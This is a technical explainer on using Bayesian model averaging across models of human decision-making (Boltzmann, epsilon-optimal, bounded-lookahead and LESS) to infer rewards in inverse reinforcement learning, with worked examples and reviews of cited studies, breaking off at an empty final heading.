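# Bayesian model averaging over models of human choice in reward learning

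## What is averaged, and why one model of the person is not enough

Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for drawing conclusions when it is unclear which of several models produced the data. It weights each model by how well it predicted the data, then averages their conclusions using those weights. Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their choices, usually so that it can act for them. Averaging applies there because choices are an imperfect record of wants. People pass up the better option out of haste or habit, or because they hold a false belief or did not look far enough ahead, so a system that infers wants from choices has to assume something about the mistakes people make.

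Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which scores states or outcomes, from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a four-state problem in which at least three reward functions, each with its high reward in a different state, are reasonable explanations of the same behaviour. They therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of looking for a single answer.

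### From choices to a distribution over rewards

Let θ stand for the unknown numbers that fix the person's reward function, for instance how much a driver minds ten minutes of delay compared with a pound of toll. The calculation begins with a prior, p(θ), which gives the probability of each value of θ before the system has seen any choices. It also needs a choice model: a rule that gives the probability of each choice the person could make, for every value of θ. Multiplying together the probabilities of the choices the person did make, D, gives the likelihood, p(D | θ). Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

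p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the spread of the posterior shows which situations the demonstrations never covered, and that a system can use it to limit its losses in bad cases instead of maximising its average return.

The person's psychology enters this calculation only through the likelihood. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) makes this structure explicit, with one distribution over reward functions and, for each reward function, another over the policies (rules for acting) that a person with that reward might follow. An analyst who prefers a different account of the person changes only the likelihood function, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. This makes it easy to use new choice models, but the posterior depends on whatever the choice model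 assumes, and its width does not show this dependence. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Bayesian posterior as holding the full state of knowledge "subject to the chosen parametric representation", which is an important qualification in reward learning.

### The Boltzmann model, and a case where it misleads

The usual choice model is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

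P(a | θ) = exp(β V(a, θ)) / Σ_b exp(β V(b, θ))

Here V(a, θ) is the value of option a to a person with reward parameter θ, and the sum runs over all the options. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they take the best option approaches 1. For a given β, the choice probabilities depend only on differences in value. With β = 1 and two options, a person picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 88% if it is better by 2. For sequences of decisions, Ramachandran and Amir took V to be the total discounted reward from taking the action now and acting optimally afterwards. They assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time.

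*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists earlier studies in which the model predicted human actions well or supported accurate learning from demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extended it to feedback other than demonstrations, such as telling a robot to keep away from water, by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of things the person could have said or done. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that the model is still the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of AI outputs. Standard practice there is to keep β fixed.

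Suppose a person chooses between two roads. Road A gives a reward of 1 now. Road B gives nothing now and a reward of r later, where r is either 0 or 3, and the system assigns each value a prior probability of 1/2. In this example r is θ, and there is no discounting. The person takes road A on 8 of 10 trips.

If r = 0, road A is worth 1 more than B, so the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives A probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If r = 3, B is worth 2 more, and the probability of A falls to 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. The ten trips therefore have likelihood 0.731⁸ × 0.269² = 0.0059 under r = 0, and 0.119⁸ × 0.881² = 0.00000003 under r = 3. The priors are equal, so the posterior probability of r = 3 is the second likelihood divided by the sum of both, about 5 in a million.

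A system with that posterior is almost certain that road B leads to nothing the person wants. But the person may not have looked past the first step. Someone who looks only one step ahead compares 1 with 0. If they are otherwise as noisy as the Boltzmann person, they take road A with probability 0.731 whatever r is, so their ten trips carry no information about r.

### Why a better single model is not the answer

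*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that people depart from optimal choice systematically, because of persistent false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as time inconsistency, in which a person's ranking of two options changes as the options draw near. An analyst who models these departures as unstructured error may draw mistaken conclusions about the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the Boltzmann model is not really a model of limited rationality, since a person who followed it exactly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly before choosing noisily among them.

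In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use the Boltzmann rule as a description of behaviour and argue that it can fit even when the underlying process never computes the values. This reply to the last point seems right, but it only helps when the errors scatter around the better option. In the two-roads case, all the errors lean towards road A.

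Some of the early evidence that Bayesian reward inference works for people who don't choose as its model assumes is weaker than it looks. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that were not Boltzmann. One was a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and another maximised reward over only the next k steps. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered both rewards and policies better than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. However, they set k slightly below the full horizon, and an agent that plans that far ahead will tend to choose much like one that plans over the full horizon. The result is little evidence of how well the method would work for a person who looks only one step ahead.

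Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, report that engineers regularly ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour in a usable format, and that they have to answer that none exists. Theories that treat people as rational apply to any new situation but are false. The many known heuristics and biases describe particular cases more accurately but are hard to apply to new ones, because it is unclear which heuristic will dominate. They also review work by Peterson and colleagues on human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. An unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory on the full data set, but a mixture of the classic theories did as well as the network and needed far less data. This is some reason to keep several theories, although the finding does not transfer directly to inferring rewards,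 because the work aimed to predict choices between gambles with stated odds.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) observes that reward inference methods traditionally assume one specific, known model of behaviour, and that their conclusions can be highly brittle when that model is wrong.

### The averaging formula

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, described the underlying mistake in statistics at large. Analysts select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which leaves out the uncertainty about the selection and produces over-confident inferences. For a quantity that appears in every candidate model, Fragoso and Louzada (2015) give the remedy as a weighted average of posteriors. With the reward parameter as that quantity, it reads:

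p(θ | D) = Σ_M p(θ | D, M) p(M | D), where p(M | D) ∝ p(D | M) p(M)

- p(θ | D, M) is the posterior over rewards that the system would reach if choice model M were the only one.
- p(M) is the prior probability of the choice model, before any choices.
- p(D | M) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood: the probability that the model gave to the observed choices, averaged over its prior on all its parameters, including θ.
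- p(M | D) is the model weight, the posterior probability of the choice model.
- p(θ | D), on the left, is the averaged posterior.

The formula requires θ to mean the same thing under every model. In the Boltzmann model, however, only the product of β and the values affects the choices, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. Abels and colleagues remove this ambiguity by making the sizes of their preference weights add up to 1. In the two-roads example, the known payment of 1 on road A fixes the scale.

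Now give the Boltzmann model and the one-step model prior weight 1/2 each. The evidence for the Boltzmann model is ½ × 0.0059 + ½ × 0.00000003, or 0.00295. For the one-step model it is 0.0059, since r makes no difference to its predictions. The ratio is 1 to 2, and the model weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The averaged probability of r = 3 is then

1/3 × 0.000005 + 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 1/3.

A table of the four combinations of model and reward shows where the third comes from.

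| Choice model | r | Chance of road A per trip | Probability of the ten trips | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0 | 0.731 | 0.0059 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Boltzmann | 3 | 0.119 | 0.00000003 | 1/4 | about 2 in a million |
| One step ahead | 0 | 0.731 | 0.0059 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One step ahead | 3 | 0.731 | 0.0059 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The trips rule out one combination without changing the relative plausibility of the other three. The one-step model ends up with twice the weight of the Boltzmann model, even though its best prediction is no better, because half of the Boltzmann model's prior was on a value of r that the trips contradicted.

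Both models put the chance of road A on the eleventh trip at 0.731, so averaging them doesn't change the prediction. The statistical literature mostly judges model averaging by its predictions, where the gains can be modest. In a liver-disease example from the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, the death rate among patients labelled high-risk by averaging was 81%, against 75% and 72% for two methods that pick a single model. One commentator on the tutorial found this advantage unimpressive, given standard errors of 5 or 6 points. In reward learning, prediction is the wrong measure of the benefit, because models can predict every choice identically while implying different things about what the person wants.

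### Averaging over models versus inferring β

Many reward-learning systems already infer β along with the reward, but this covers only part of the uncertainty about the person. If r = 3, road B is worth 2 more than road A, and no value of β takes the chance of road A above one half. The best fit for r = 3 is β = 0, which treats the ten trips as coin flips and gives them probability 0.00098. With r = 0 and its own best β, about 1.4, that probability is 0.0067, about seven times as high. Inferring β can therefore raise the probability of r = 3 well above 5 in a million, but only by treating the person as someone who chooses nearly at random. No value of β can represent a person who chooses with some care but does not look ahead.

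An analyst can build a larger family of models. Abels and colleagues fit five behavioural parameters together with the preferences: β, a discount on future outcomes, a probability ω of planning only one step ahead on any given decision, a bias towards repeating the last action, and a rate of random lapses. They compute the joint posterior over both, then integrate out the behavioural parameters. Their subjects were language-model agents playing social-dilemma games, not people. Joint estimation predicted these agents' held-out choices better than restricted versions and an optimal-planning benchmark did.

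This is close to model averaging, where the model label M is formally one more unknown, but the assumptions differ. Averaging the Boltzmann and one-step models assumes that a person follows the same model on all ten trips, whereas ω lets them switch from trip to trip. With β = 1 and a uniform prior on ω, the probability of r = 3 is 0.18 rather than 1/3, because a person who wants road B and looks ahead even some of the time should have taken it more often.

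### Calibration and misspecification

The averaged posterior gives r = 3 a probability of 1/3, and one way to test that number is to check calibration. A system is calibrated if the rewards to which it gives probability p turn out to be the true ones about a fraction p of the time. If 4,000 people, 1,000 for each row of the table, make ten trips apiece, about 266 people in each of three rows will take road A exactly 8 times. In the row with the Boltzmann model and r = 3, almost certainly nobody will. Of the roughly 800 people with that record, one in three has r = 3, so the averaged posterior is calibrated. For the same people, the Boltzmann posterior gives r = 3 a probability of 5 in a million, which is far too low.

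This agreement is expected because the 4,000 people follow the prior exactly. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) states that averaging is optimal over repeated draws of both the models and their parameters from the prior, if that prior is correct. This guarantee does not cover calibration for one particular person, or for a population with a different mix of types.

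The guarantee also requires that one of the candidate models match the process that produced the data. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) defines misspecification as the case where no candidate matches that process at any setting of its parameters. By this definition, a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1 is misspecified for a person whose β is 2. Letting β vary fixes that problem, but it doesn't help if the person takes road A on Tuesday because they took it on Monday.

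Statisticians call a set of candidate models M-closed if it contains the true process. They call it M-complete if it omits the true process but somebody could conceive of that process, and usually M-open if nobody can write the process down. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) warns that usage of M-complete and M-open is not settled. For reward learning, that distinction matters less than whether the set contains the true process at all, which it usually doesn't if Ho and Griffiths are right about the state of psychology.

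It is unclear what p(M) means when the analyst already believes that every M is false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges this problem and proceeds on the assumption that its readers are comfortable with such priors. This is somewhat easier to justify in economics, because economists can eventually check a forecast against the actual figure, whereas nobody ever observes θ. With enough choices, the weights will generally settle on the model that predicts those choices best. But in the two-roads table, three rows predict equally well, and one of them gives the opposite answer about road B from the other two.

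## Choosing candidate models for demonstrated behaviour

A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task, such as a driver's route or the path a person guides a robot arm along. Averaging cannot correct an error that every candidate shares, so the choice of candidates matters. A model is worth adding if it predicts mistakes that the others don't or implies a different reward from the same behaviour.

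Four kinds of model meet that test for demonstrations. Under the Boltzmann model, people make mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Under the ε-optimal model, they make mistakes at a constant rate, or keep the total reward lost to mistakes within a limit. Under a bounded-lookahead model, they make mistakes because some consequences lie too far ahead for them to consider. LESS changes how similar options share probability.

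### Boltzmann over actions and over trajectories

For sequences of decisions the Boltzmann model has two forms. In the action-level form, the person makes a fresh noisy choice at every step:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the value that Ramachandran and Amir used, which assumes optimal behaviour after action a in state s. The trajectory-level form applies the exponential once, to the whole course of behaviour. *X-MEN* (2022) gives the probability of a trajectory τ, a complete sequence of states and actions, as

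P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(R_θ(τ)) × D(τ)

where R_θ(τ) is the total discounted reward along the trajectory and D(τ) is the probability of the chance events on the way. This version has no separate β, so the scale of the rewards does its work.

The action-level and trajectory-level forms make different predictions when one action leads to more routes than another. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a single road or right towards a fork with three roads, and all four routes are worth 1. At the action level, turning left and turning right are both worth 1, so the driver turns left half the time. At the trajectory level, the driver chooses among four equally good routes, so they turn left 25% of the time. If a driver does turn left on half of their trips, the trajectory-level model implies that the left route is better than each of the others by ln 3, or about 1.1, even though all four may be equally good.

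This difference is easy to miss because the literature often describes action-level and trajectory-level models as equivalent when actions have deterministic outcomes. For instance, *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the maximum causal entropy model and the trajectory-level model are identical in that case. The equivalence does not extend to a Boltzmann model that uses Q*, which is a different action-level model. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that maximum causal entropy assumes the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus raises the value of the fork from 1 to 1 + ln 3, which brings the chance of turning left back down to 25%.

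The two forms differ more when outcomes depend on chance. Consider a person choosing between a certain payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both are worth 1 on average, so the action-level model predicts an even split. The trajectory-level formula gives the payment a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble a weight of ½e⁰ + ½e² = 4.19, so it predicts that the person gambles 61% of the time. The formula exponentiates before it averages, so a lucky outcome raises the gamble's weight more than an unlucky one lowers it. If the person gambled half the time, the formula would imply that the certain payment is worth 1.43.

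Gleave and Toyer reach a similar conclusion by considering entropy. The entropy of whole trajectories includes randomness from both the environment and the person, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy". The trajectory-level form is therefore a poor candidate when outcomes depend on chance. It makes more sense when a person chooses a whole path at once and the path turns out as they expect, as when they guide a robot arm across a table.

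Both forms let an analyst infer which option is better and by how much. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some problems with one state and two actions, perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely. For example, if road A is always better, a perfectly rational driver takes it every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 100, but a Boltzmann driver takes it more often the larger its advantage. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* draws the same contrast for people who are still learning a task. An analyst who assumes only that the learner's average shortfall disappears over time can infer only the preferred action in each state, but can bound the error in the whole reward function if the learner is Boltzmann.

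All of this information about size comes from the frequency of mistakes, so its accuracy depends on the model of mistakes and on β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of wrong values of β in gridworlds (small mazes of square cells), with demonstrators ranging from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, inference worked best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. Overall, a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate. A likely reason is that the model gives any mistake almost no probability when β is high, so a single mistake can distort the inferred reward.

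The action-level Boltzmann model belongs in nearly every candidate set. People tend to avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones, as the model predicts, and leaving it out would make results hard to compare with earlier work.

### The ε-optimal model as a fixed rate of error

In one sense of the term, an ε-optimal person takes the best action most of the time and picks at random on a fraction ε of occasions. With n available actions,

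P(a | s, θ) = (1 − ε) × [1 if a is best, otherwise 0] + ε/n

and if several actions tie for best, they share the first part equally. The mistakes in this model have nothing to do with the stakes. With two options and ε = 0.2, the person takes the worse one 10% of the time, whether it is worse by 1 or by 5. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 puts those two figures at 27% and 0.7%.

The models differ most in how they treat a single large mistake. Suppose a driver's record contains one turn that earned 10 units less reward than the alternative. The Boltzmann model gives that turn a probability of 5 in 100,000, and the fixed-error model gives it 1 in 10. An analyst with only the Boltzmann model has to either lower β for all of the driver's choices or conclude that the driver wanted to go where the turn led. Adding the fixed-error model lets the analyst consider that the turn was an error, such as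 a missed exit.

The drawback of the fixed-error model is that doubling the gap in value between the best action and the next best leaves every choice probability unchanged. The data can therefore determine only which action is best in each state, not how much better it is.

Using the Boltzmann model for a person with a fixed error rate does limited harm if the analyst only needs a good policy. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate that, given unlimited data, the Boltzmann assumption leads to the correct optimal policies only if the person takes optimal actions most frequently. Someone with a fixed error rate below 1 meets that condition. The inferred reward sizes will still be wrong, which matters when the system has to trade one thing the person wants against another.

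The fixed-error model is a sensible candidate when mistakes come from slips of the hand, lapses of attention or recording errors. It is less convincing for slow, deliberate choices, where a person has time to notice that one option is terrible.

### The ε-optimal model as a limit on the total shortfall

The other sense of ε-optimal applies to the policy as a whole. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible, wherever the mistakes fall. The person may make the same mistake every day and no others, as long as this lowers the policy's value by no more than ε.

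Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this into a prior on the optimality of demonstrations. They describe choosing a parametric form such as the Boltzmann formula as "rather awkward and hard to justify", and they consider it more natural to say how close to optimal the demonstrator probably is. For a policy π, they define the set of rewards under which it falls short by less than ε, even in its worst state:

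R_ε(π) = {θ : max_s [V*_θ(s) − V^π_θ(s)] < ε}

V* is the value of optimal behaviour and V^π the value of the person's policy. The analyst then works through four steps:

1. Use the demonstrations to compute a posterior over the person's policy, without considering rewards.
2. For each likely policy and each possible reward, calculate the shortfall.
3. For each value of ε, share the probability among the rewards in R_ε(π), equally or according to some prior measure.
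4. Average over ε. One choice of prior is exponential, with P(shortfall < ε) = 1 − exp(−cε), so that a large c expresses confidence in the demonstrator.

In the two-roads example, suppose the person's policy is to take road A with a probability of exactly 80%. If r = 0, the best possible value is 1 and the policy earns 0.8, a shortfall of 0.2. If r = 3, the best possible value is 3 and the policy earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, a shortfall of 1.6. The set contains only r = 0 when ε is between 0.2 and 1.6, and both rewards, with equal shares, when ε is above 1.6. If we take c = 1 and discard values of ε below 0.2, for which the set is empty, the probability of r = 3 is ½ × e^(−1.4), or about 12%.

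The Boltzmann posterior for r = 3, given the same behaviour, was 5 in a million. Under that model, if r = 3, the eight trips on road A are eight separate mistakes, and they far outweigh the two trips on road B, which favour r = 3. A thousand more trips at the same rate would make r = 3 even less probable. The optimality prior counts the policy's shortfall only once, so further trips confirm that the person takes road A 80% of the time but leave the probability of r = 3 near 12%. The choice between the models therefore depends on whether a person's mistakes are independent. If somebody settled on road A years ago and never thought about it again, their thousandth trip adds little to the evidence from the first ten.

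The construction of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf doesn't fit directly into the averaging formula, which uses the probability of the choices given θ. In their model the policy comes first and the reward follows from it, so the evidence depends only on the prior over policies. The implied prior over rewards may also differ from the one the other candidates share. An analyst can restore the usual order by fixing θ first and treating all policies within ε of the best as equally likely. With the same exponential prior on ε and the original ten trips, the probability of r = 3 is 16% in this version.

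*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that does not use probabilities. It takes several demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of optimal behaviour, and keeps every reward consistent with all of the limits. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so the set of rewards can only shrink as data arrive. The method has to fix the scale of the rewards, because otherwise any reward would satisfy the limits if it were scaled close enough to zero. Degenerate rewards still remain, such as a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good.

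They also prove that a maximum entropy estimate can stay wrong by a fixed amount in cases where the error of their own set is arbitrarily small. They attribute this to maximum likelihood's tendency to assign more reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, even when it is a common mistake. Their method returns a set without weights, so it cannot be a candidate in an average. It could still be used to check an average, because an averaged posterior that favours rewards outside the set implies larger shortfalls than the analyst declared.

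A shortfall model is most useful when an analyst knows roughly how good the person is at the task but cannot explain their individual mistakes.

### Bounded lookahead

A person with bounded lookahead plans h steps ahead and ignores everything later. The formula comes from value iteration, a standard procedure that computes the value of every state by working backwards from the end of the plan. Chan and colleagues model a short-sighted person as one who stops after h rounds:

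V_0(s) = 0

V_{i+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) [r_θ(s, a, s') + γ V_i(s')]

P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. With h = 1, only the immediate reward counts. As h grows, the person's choices approach those of a full planner.

The procedure produces values, and turning them into choice probabilities also requires a rule for errors. An analyst can put the h-step values into the Boltzmann formula in place of Q*, as was done for the one-step person in the two-roads example, or combine them with a fixed error rate. In both cases the most frequent action may be wrong, because errors from limited foresight are all biased in the same direction. This violates the condition from Skalse and Abate, so a Boltzmann model can yield the wrong policy however much data is available.

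Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld that has one reward nearby and another further away. A full planner goes to the near reward only if the far one isn't much larger. A person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the near reward because it is the only one within view. As in the two-roads example, the Boltzmann model then implies that the far reward is small. In their simulations, modelling a biased person as Boltzmann could produce a posterior worse than the prior.

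A lowered discount factor is the other common model of short-sightedness. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that no discount factor γ′, with or without rescaling, can reproduce a cut-off at step h. The cut-off gives rewards beyond step h a weight of exactly zero, while discounting gives a reward k steps away the weight γ′^k, which is always positive.

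Whether an analyst assumes discounting or a finite horizon can greatly affect reward inference. Suppose a person can have 1 now or r in three steps' time. Someone with a discount factor of γ′ = 0.5 values the later reward at r/8 and will wait for it if r is above 8. If they make no errors and take the 1, an analyst learns that r is at most 8. Someone with a three-step horizon counts only rewards now and at the next two steps, so they take the 1 whatever r is, and the analyst learns nothing about r from their choice.

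Chan and colleagues simulated people whose lookahead had a cut-off and inferred their rewards with a discounting model, then did the reverse. Both mismatched models gave the true reward more probability, on average, than the Boltzmann assumption, which ignores short-sightedness. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong parameter value also often did better than Boltzmann, which supports including a lookahead model even when h is uncertain. If distant rewards will affect what the system does, the cut-off and discounting models should both be candidates, because they treat those rewards differently.

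When the model of the demonstrator is correct, short-sighted behaviour can reveal more about the reward than good planning does. Chan and colleagues simulated a motorway merge and compared planners with horizons of 3, 5 and 7 steps under four possible reward settings. If the four settings are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is ln 4 = 1.386 nats (a nat is the unit of log probability when using natural logarithms). Observing the 3-step planner removed 0.696 nats, and observing the 7-step planner removed 0.004. The 7-step planner merged in much the same way under every reward setting, whereas the shorter-horizon planners swerved off the road to overtake when the reward gave enough weight to speed.

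Those experiments used simulated people. As evidence about real people, Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Huys and colleagues, in which models with a limited horizon explained choices better than a model with a full one. They also cite findings that time pressure makes planning shallower and that depth varies between people. Barnes and colleagues found in 2024 that a ten-step horizon did at least as well as an infinite one in large-scale route prediction. A single fixed h is a simplification, because planning depth also changes from one state to the next.

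The assumption that V_0 is zero may be more doubtful than any choice of h. People often have a rough idea of what lies beyond the part they have planned. A driver who knows from experience that road B turns out well can choose it without picturing the end of the journey. Setting V_0 to a learned estimate of later value allows for this. But if the estimate is accurate, the horizon hardly affects the choice, so the analyst has little chance of inferring it.

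Tasks with intermediate goals are harder to model. Somebody who needs a key to open a door that leads to a gem gets no reward until the last step. A person modelled with a cut-off would wander at random until the gem was within h steps. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models a person who searches for a plan until a random budget runs out. The person then follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens. An estimate of the distance to the goal guides the search, so the person makes progress even when the partial plan stops short of the gem.

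This model predicts runs of mistakes. A person may walk past a key, discover they need it and turn back, or use up their only key on the wrong door. Independent noise on each action would produce such sequences only by coincidence. In experiments on simple planning puzzles, the method inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning baseline. This model is the better candidate for multi-step tasks with subgoals, while the plain cut-off suits tasks where rewards arrive regularly.

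### From the duplicates problem to LESS

The trajectory-level Boltzmann model gave the single left-hand road a 25% chance because there were three roads on the right. This is a case of the duplicates problem, which affects a whole family of choice rules. In 2020, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, in *LESS is More*, traced it to Luce's choice rule from mathematical psychology:

P(o) = v(o) / Σ_{o'} v(o')

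where v(o) is a positive number that measures how desirable option o is. Setting v equal to the exponential of the reward gives the Boltzmann model. Every option in the sum counts separately, so adding a copy of one option takes probability away from all the others, although the person has gained nothing new to choose from.

The attribute rule, which Gul and colleagues proposed, avoids this by splitting the choice into two stages. The person first picks an attribute, such as "green", according to how desirable it is, and then picks an option that has it:

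P(o) = Σ_x [w(x) / Σ_{x'} w(x')] × [s(x, o) / Σ_{o'} s(x, o')]

The sum runs over the attributes of option o, w(x) is the desirability of attribute x, and s(x, o) is the degree to which option o has it, usually 0 or 1. If no two options share an attribute, the second factor is 1 and the rule reduces to Luce's.

Bobu and colleagues apply this to trajectories by treating the feature vector φ(ξ) of each trajectory ξ as its only attribute. The features are the quantities the reward depends on, such as length or distance from an obstacle. If three trajectories on the right have identical features, one on the left has different features, and all four are equally good, the model treats the person as choosing first between the two feature vectors and then among the trajectories that share the chosen one. The left trajectory therefore has probability 1/2, and each right-hand trajectory has probability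 1/6.

Exact matches are rare when features vary continuously, so the last step replaces the count of identical trajectories with a sum of similarities:

p(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(R_θ(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ') dξ'

The LESS model, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", divides the Boltzmann weight of each trajectory ξ by the density of other trajectories around ξ in feature space. Ten nearly identical routes therefore get about as much probability between them as one route on its own.

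The similarity function is a bell curve, s(x, ξ) ∝ exp(−‖x − φ(ξ)‖² / 2σ²). Its width σ, the kernel bandwidth, sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. For example, if four routes have equal reward and lie at 0, 10, 10.5 and 11 on a single feature, the route at 0 has a 46% chance of being chosen when σ = 1. With σ = 0.1, the other three no longer count as similar, and its chance falls to 25%. With σ = 100, all four count as similar, and its chance is again 25%. LESS reduces to Boltzmann at both extremes, so it only makes a distinct prediction if σ matches the scale on which people see options as alike.

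Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically by choosing the value that makes a sample of trajectories most probable under the resulting density estimate. In their printed formula, each trajectory's density includes its similarity to itself. That term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the formula has no useful maximum. The standard remedy is to leave each trajectory out of its own density estimate. The procedure still fits σ to the spread of the available trajectories rather than to people's choices, and people may group trajectories more coarsely or more finely than this σ implies. An analyst with enough choice data could infer σ along with β.

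### How density distorts Boltzmann inference

Dividing by density changes how much a demonstration reveals about the reward. For example, a person might choose between nine similar routes on the right and one on the left. We can compare the hypothesis that they don't care which side they take with the hypothesis that the side they took is worth 2 more to them. The table gives the factor by which one demonstration raises the odds that they prefer that side.

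| The person takes | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine right-hand routes | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| The single left-hand route | 4.5 | 1.76 |

Under the Boltzmann model, a person who prefers the right has nine good routes to choose from and takes any particular one with probability 10.9%, compared with 10% for a person with no preference. A demonstration on the right therefore provides almost no evidence of a preference, and a learner that uses Boltzmann infers too little from behaviour in dense regions. The left has only one route, which a person takes with probability 45% if they prefer it and 10% if they have no preference, so the learner infers a lot from one trip. Under LESS, demonstrations on the two sides are equally informative.

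"Too little" and "too much" assume that people group similar routes in the way that LESS describes. For a person who picks among ten separate routes, the Boltzmann figures are correct, and simulations by Bobu and colleagues confirmed that inference with each model works best when the model matches the person. If the person does group routes, fitting a Boltzmann model can reverse the inferred preference. With three near-identical routes worth 1 and a lone route worth 0, LESS gives the lone route a 27% chance and each of the others 24%. An analyst who fits a Boltzmann model to those frequencies will conclude that the lone route is better by about 0.1.

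An analyst can't list every trajectory and has to work with a sample, which adds accidental gaps and clusters. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed robot arm and repeated the inference with different samples of alternatives. In a task of keeping a mug away from a laptop, using one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than Boltzmann with 10 to 100 sampled alternatives, with no clear difference at 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. They suggest that the few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann result each time. If so, the agreement between its posteriors isn't a sign of accuracy. The experiment couldn't show whether those posteriors were accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

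### The LESS user study

The main evidence that people group similar routes is an online study from the same 2020 paper. Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people and excluded 3 who failed an attention test. Participants chose among routes from a start to a goal on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group saw a good route on the left, its mirror image on the right, and a bad route through the obstacle that served as the attention test. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, which had the same length and number of turns.

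In the control condition, 47.5% of participants chose left, so the odds of left were 0.475 to 0.525, or about 0.90 to 1. These odds show how attractive the left route was relative to the right, so there is no need to know the participants' rewards. With three right-hand routes, Boltzmann predicts a left share of 0.90/(0.90 + 3), or 23%. LESS treats the three as a group and predicts that the share stays at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

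That is 15 of 37 people. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The non-significant difference is weak support for LESS because the sample is small, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but the counts favour LESS over Boltzmann by a Bayes factor of about 11. Both predictions also depend on the control figure, which has a similar standard error. Neither model predicted that, among the three right-hand routes, people would prefer the one that stayed longest at the edge of the grid.

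The study supports grouping similar routes more than it supports the specific formula. Bobu and colleagues assumed a density of 3 for the right-hand routes and 1 for the left-hand route, so the data did not test the bell curve or the method for choosing σ. The participants also compared complete routes drawn on a screen. On a real road, a driver who chose one turn at a time under the action-level Boltzmann model would behave much as LESS predicts, because the right turn would count as a single option. If the candidate set contains only LESS and the trajectory-level Boltzmann model, LESS could therefore gain weight from behaviour that has nothing to do with similarity.

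LESS is most useful for continuous movement, where every path has countless similar alternatives and paths are more densely packed in some parts of the space than in others. It needs a list of the features that people use to tell options apart. If the list omits a difference that people notice, LESS may treat options as duplicates when people see them as distinct, and people's choices will be closer to what the Boltzmann model predicts.

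### Where the models disagree

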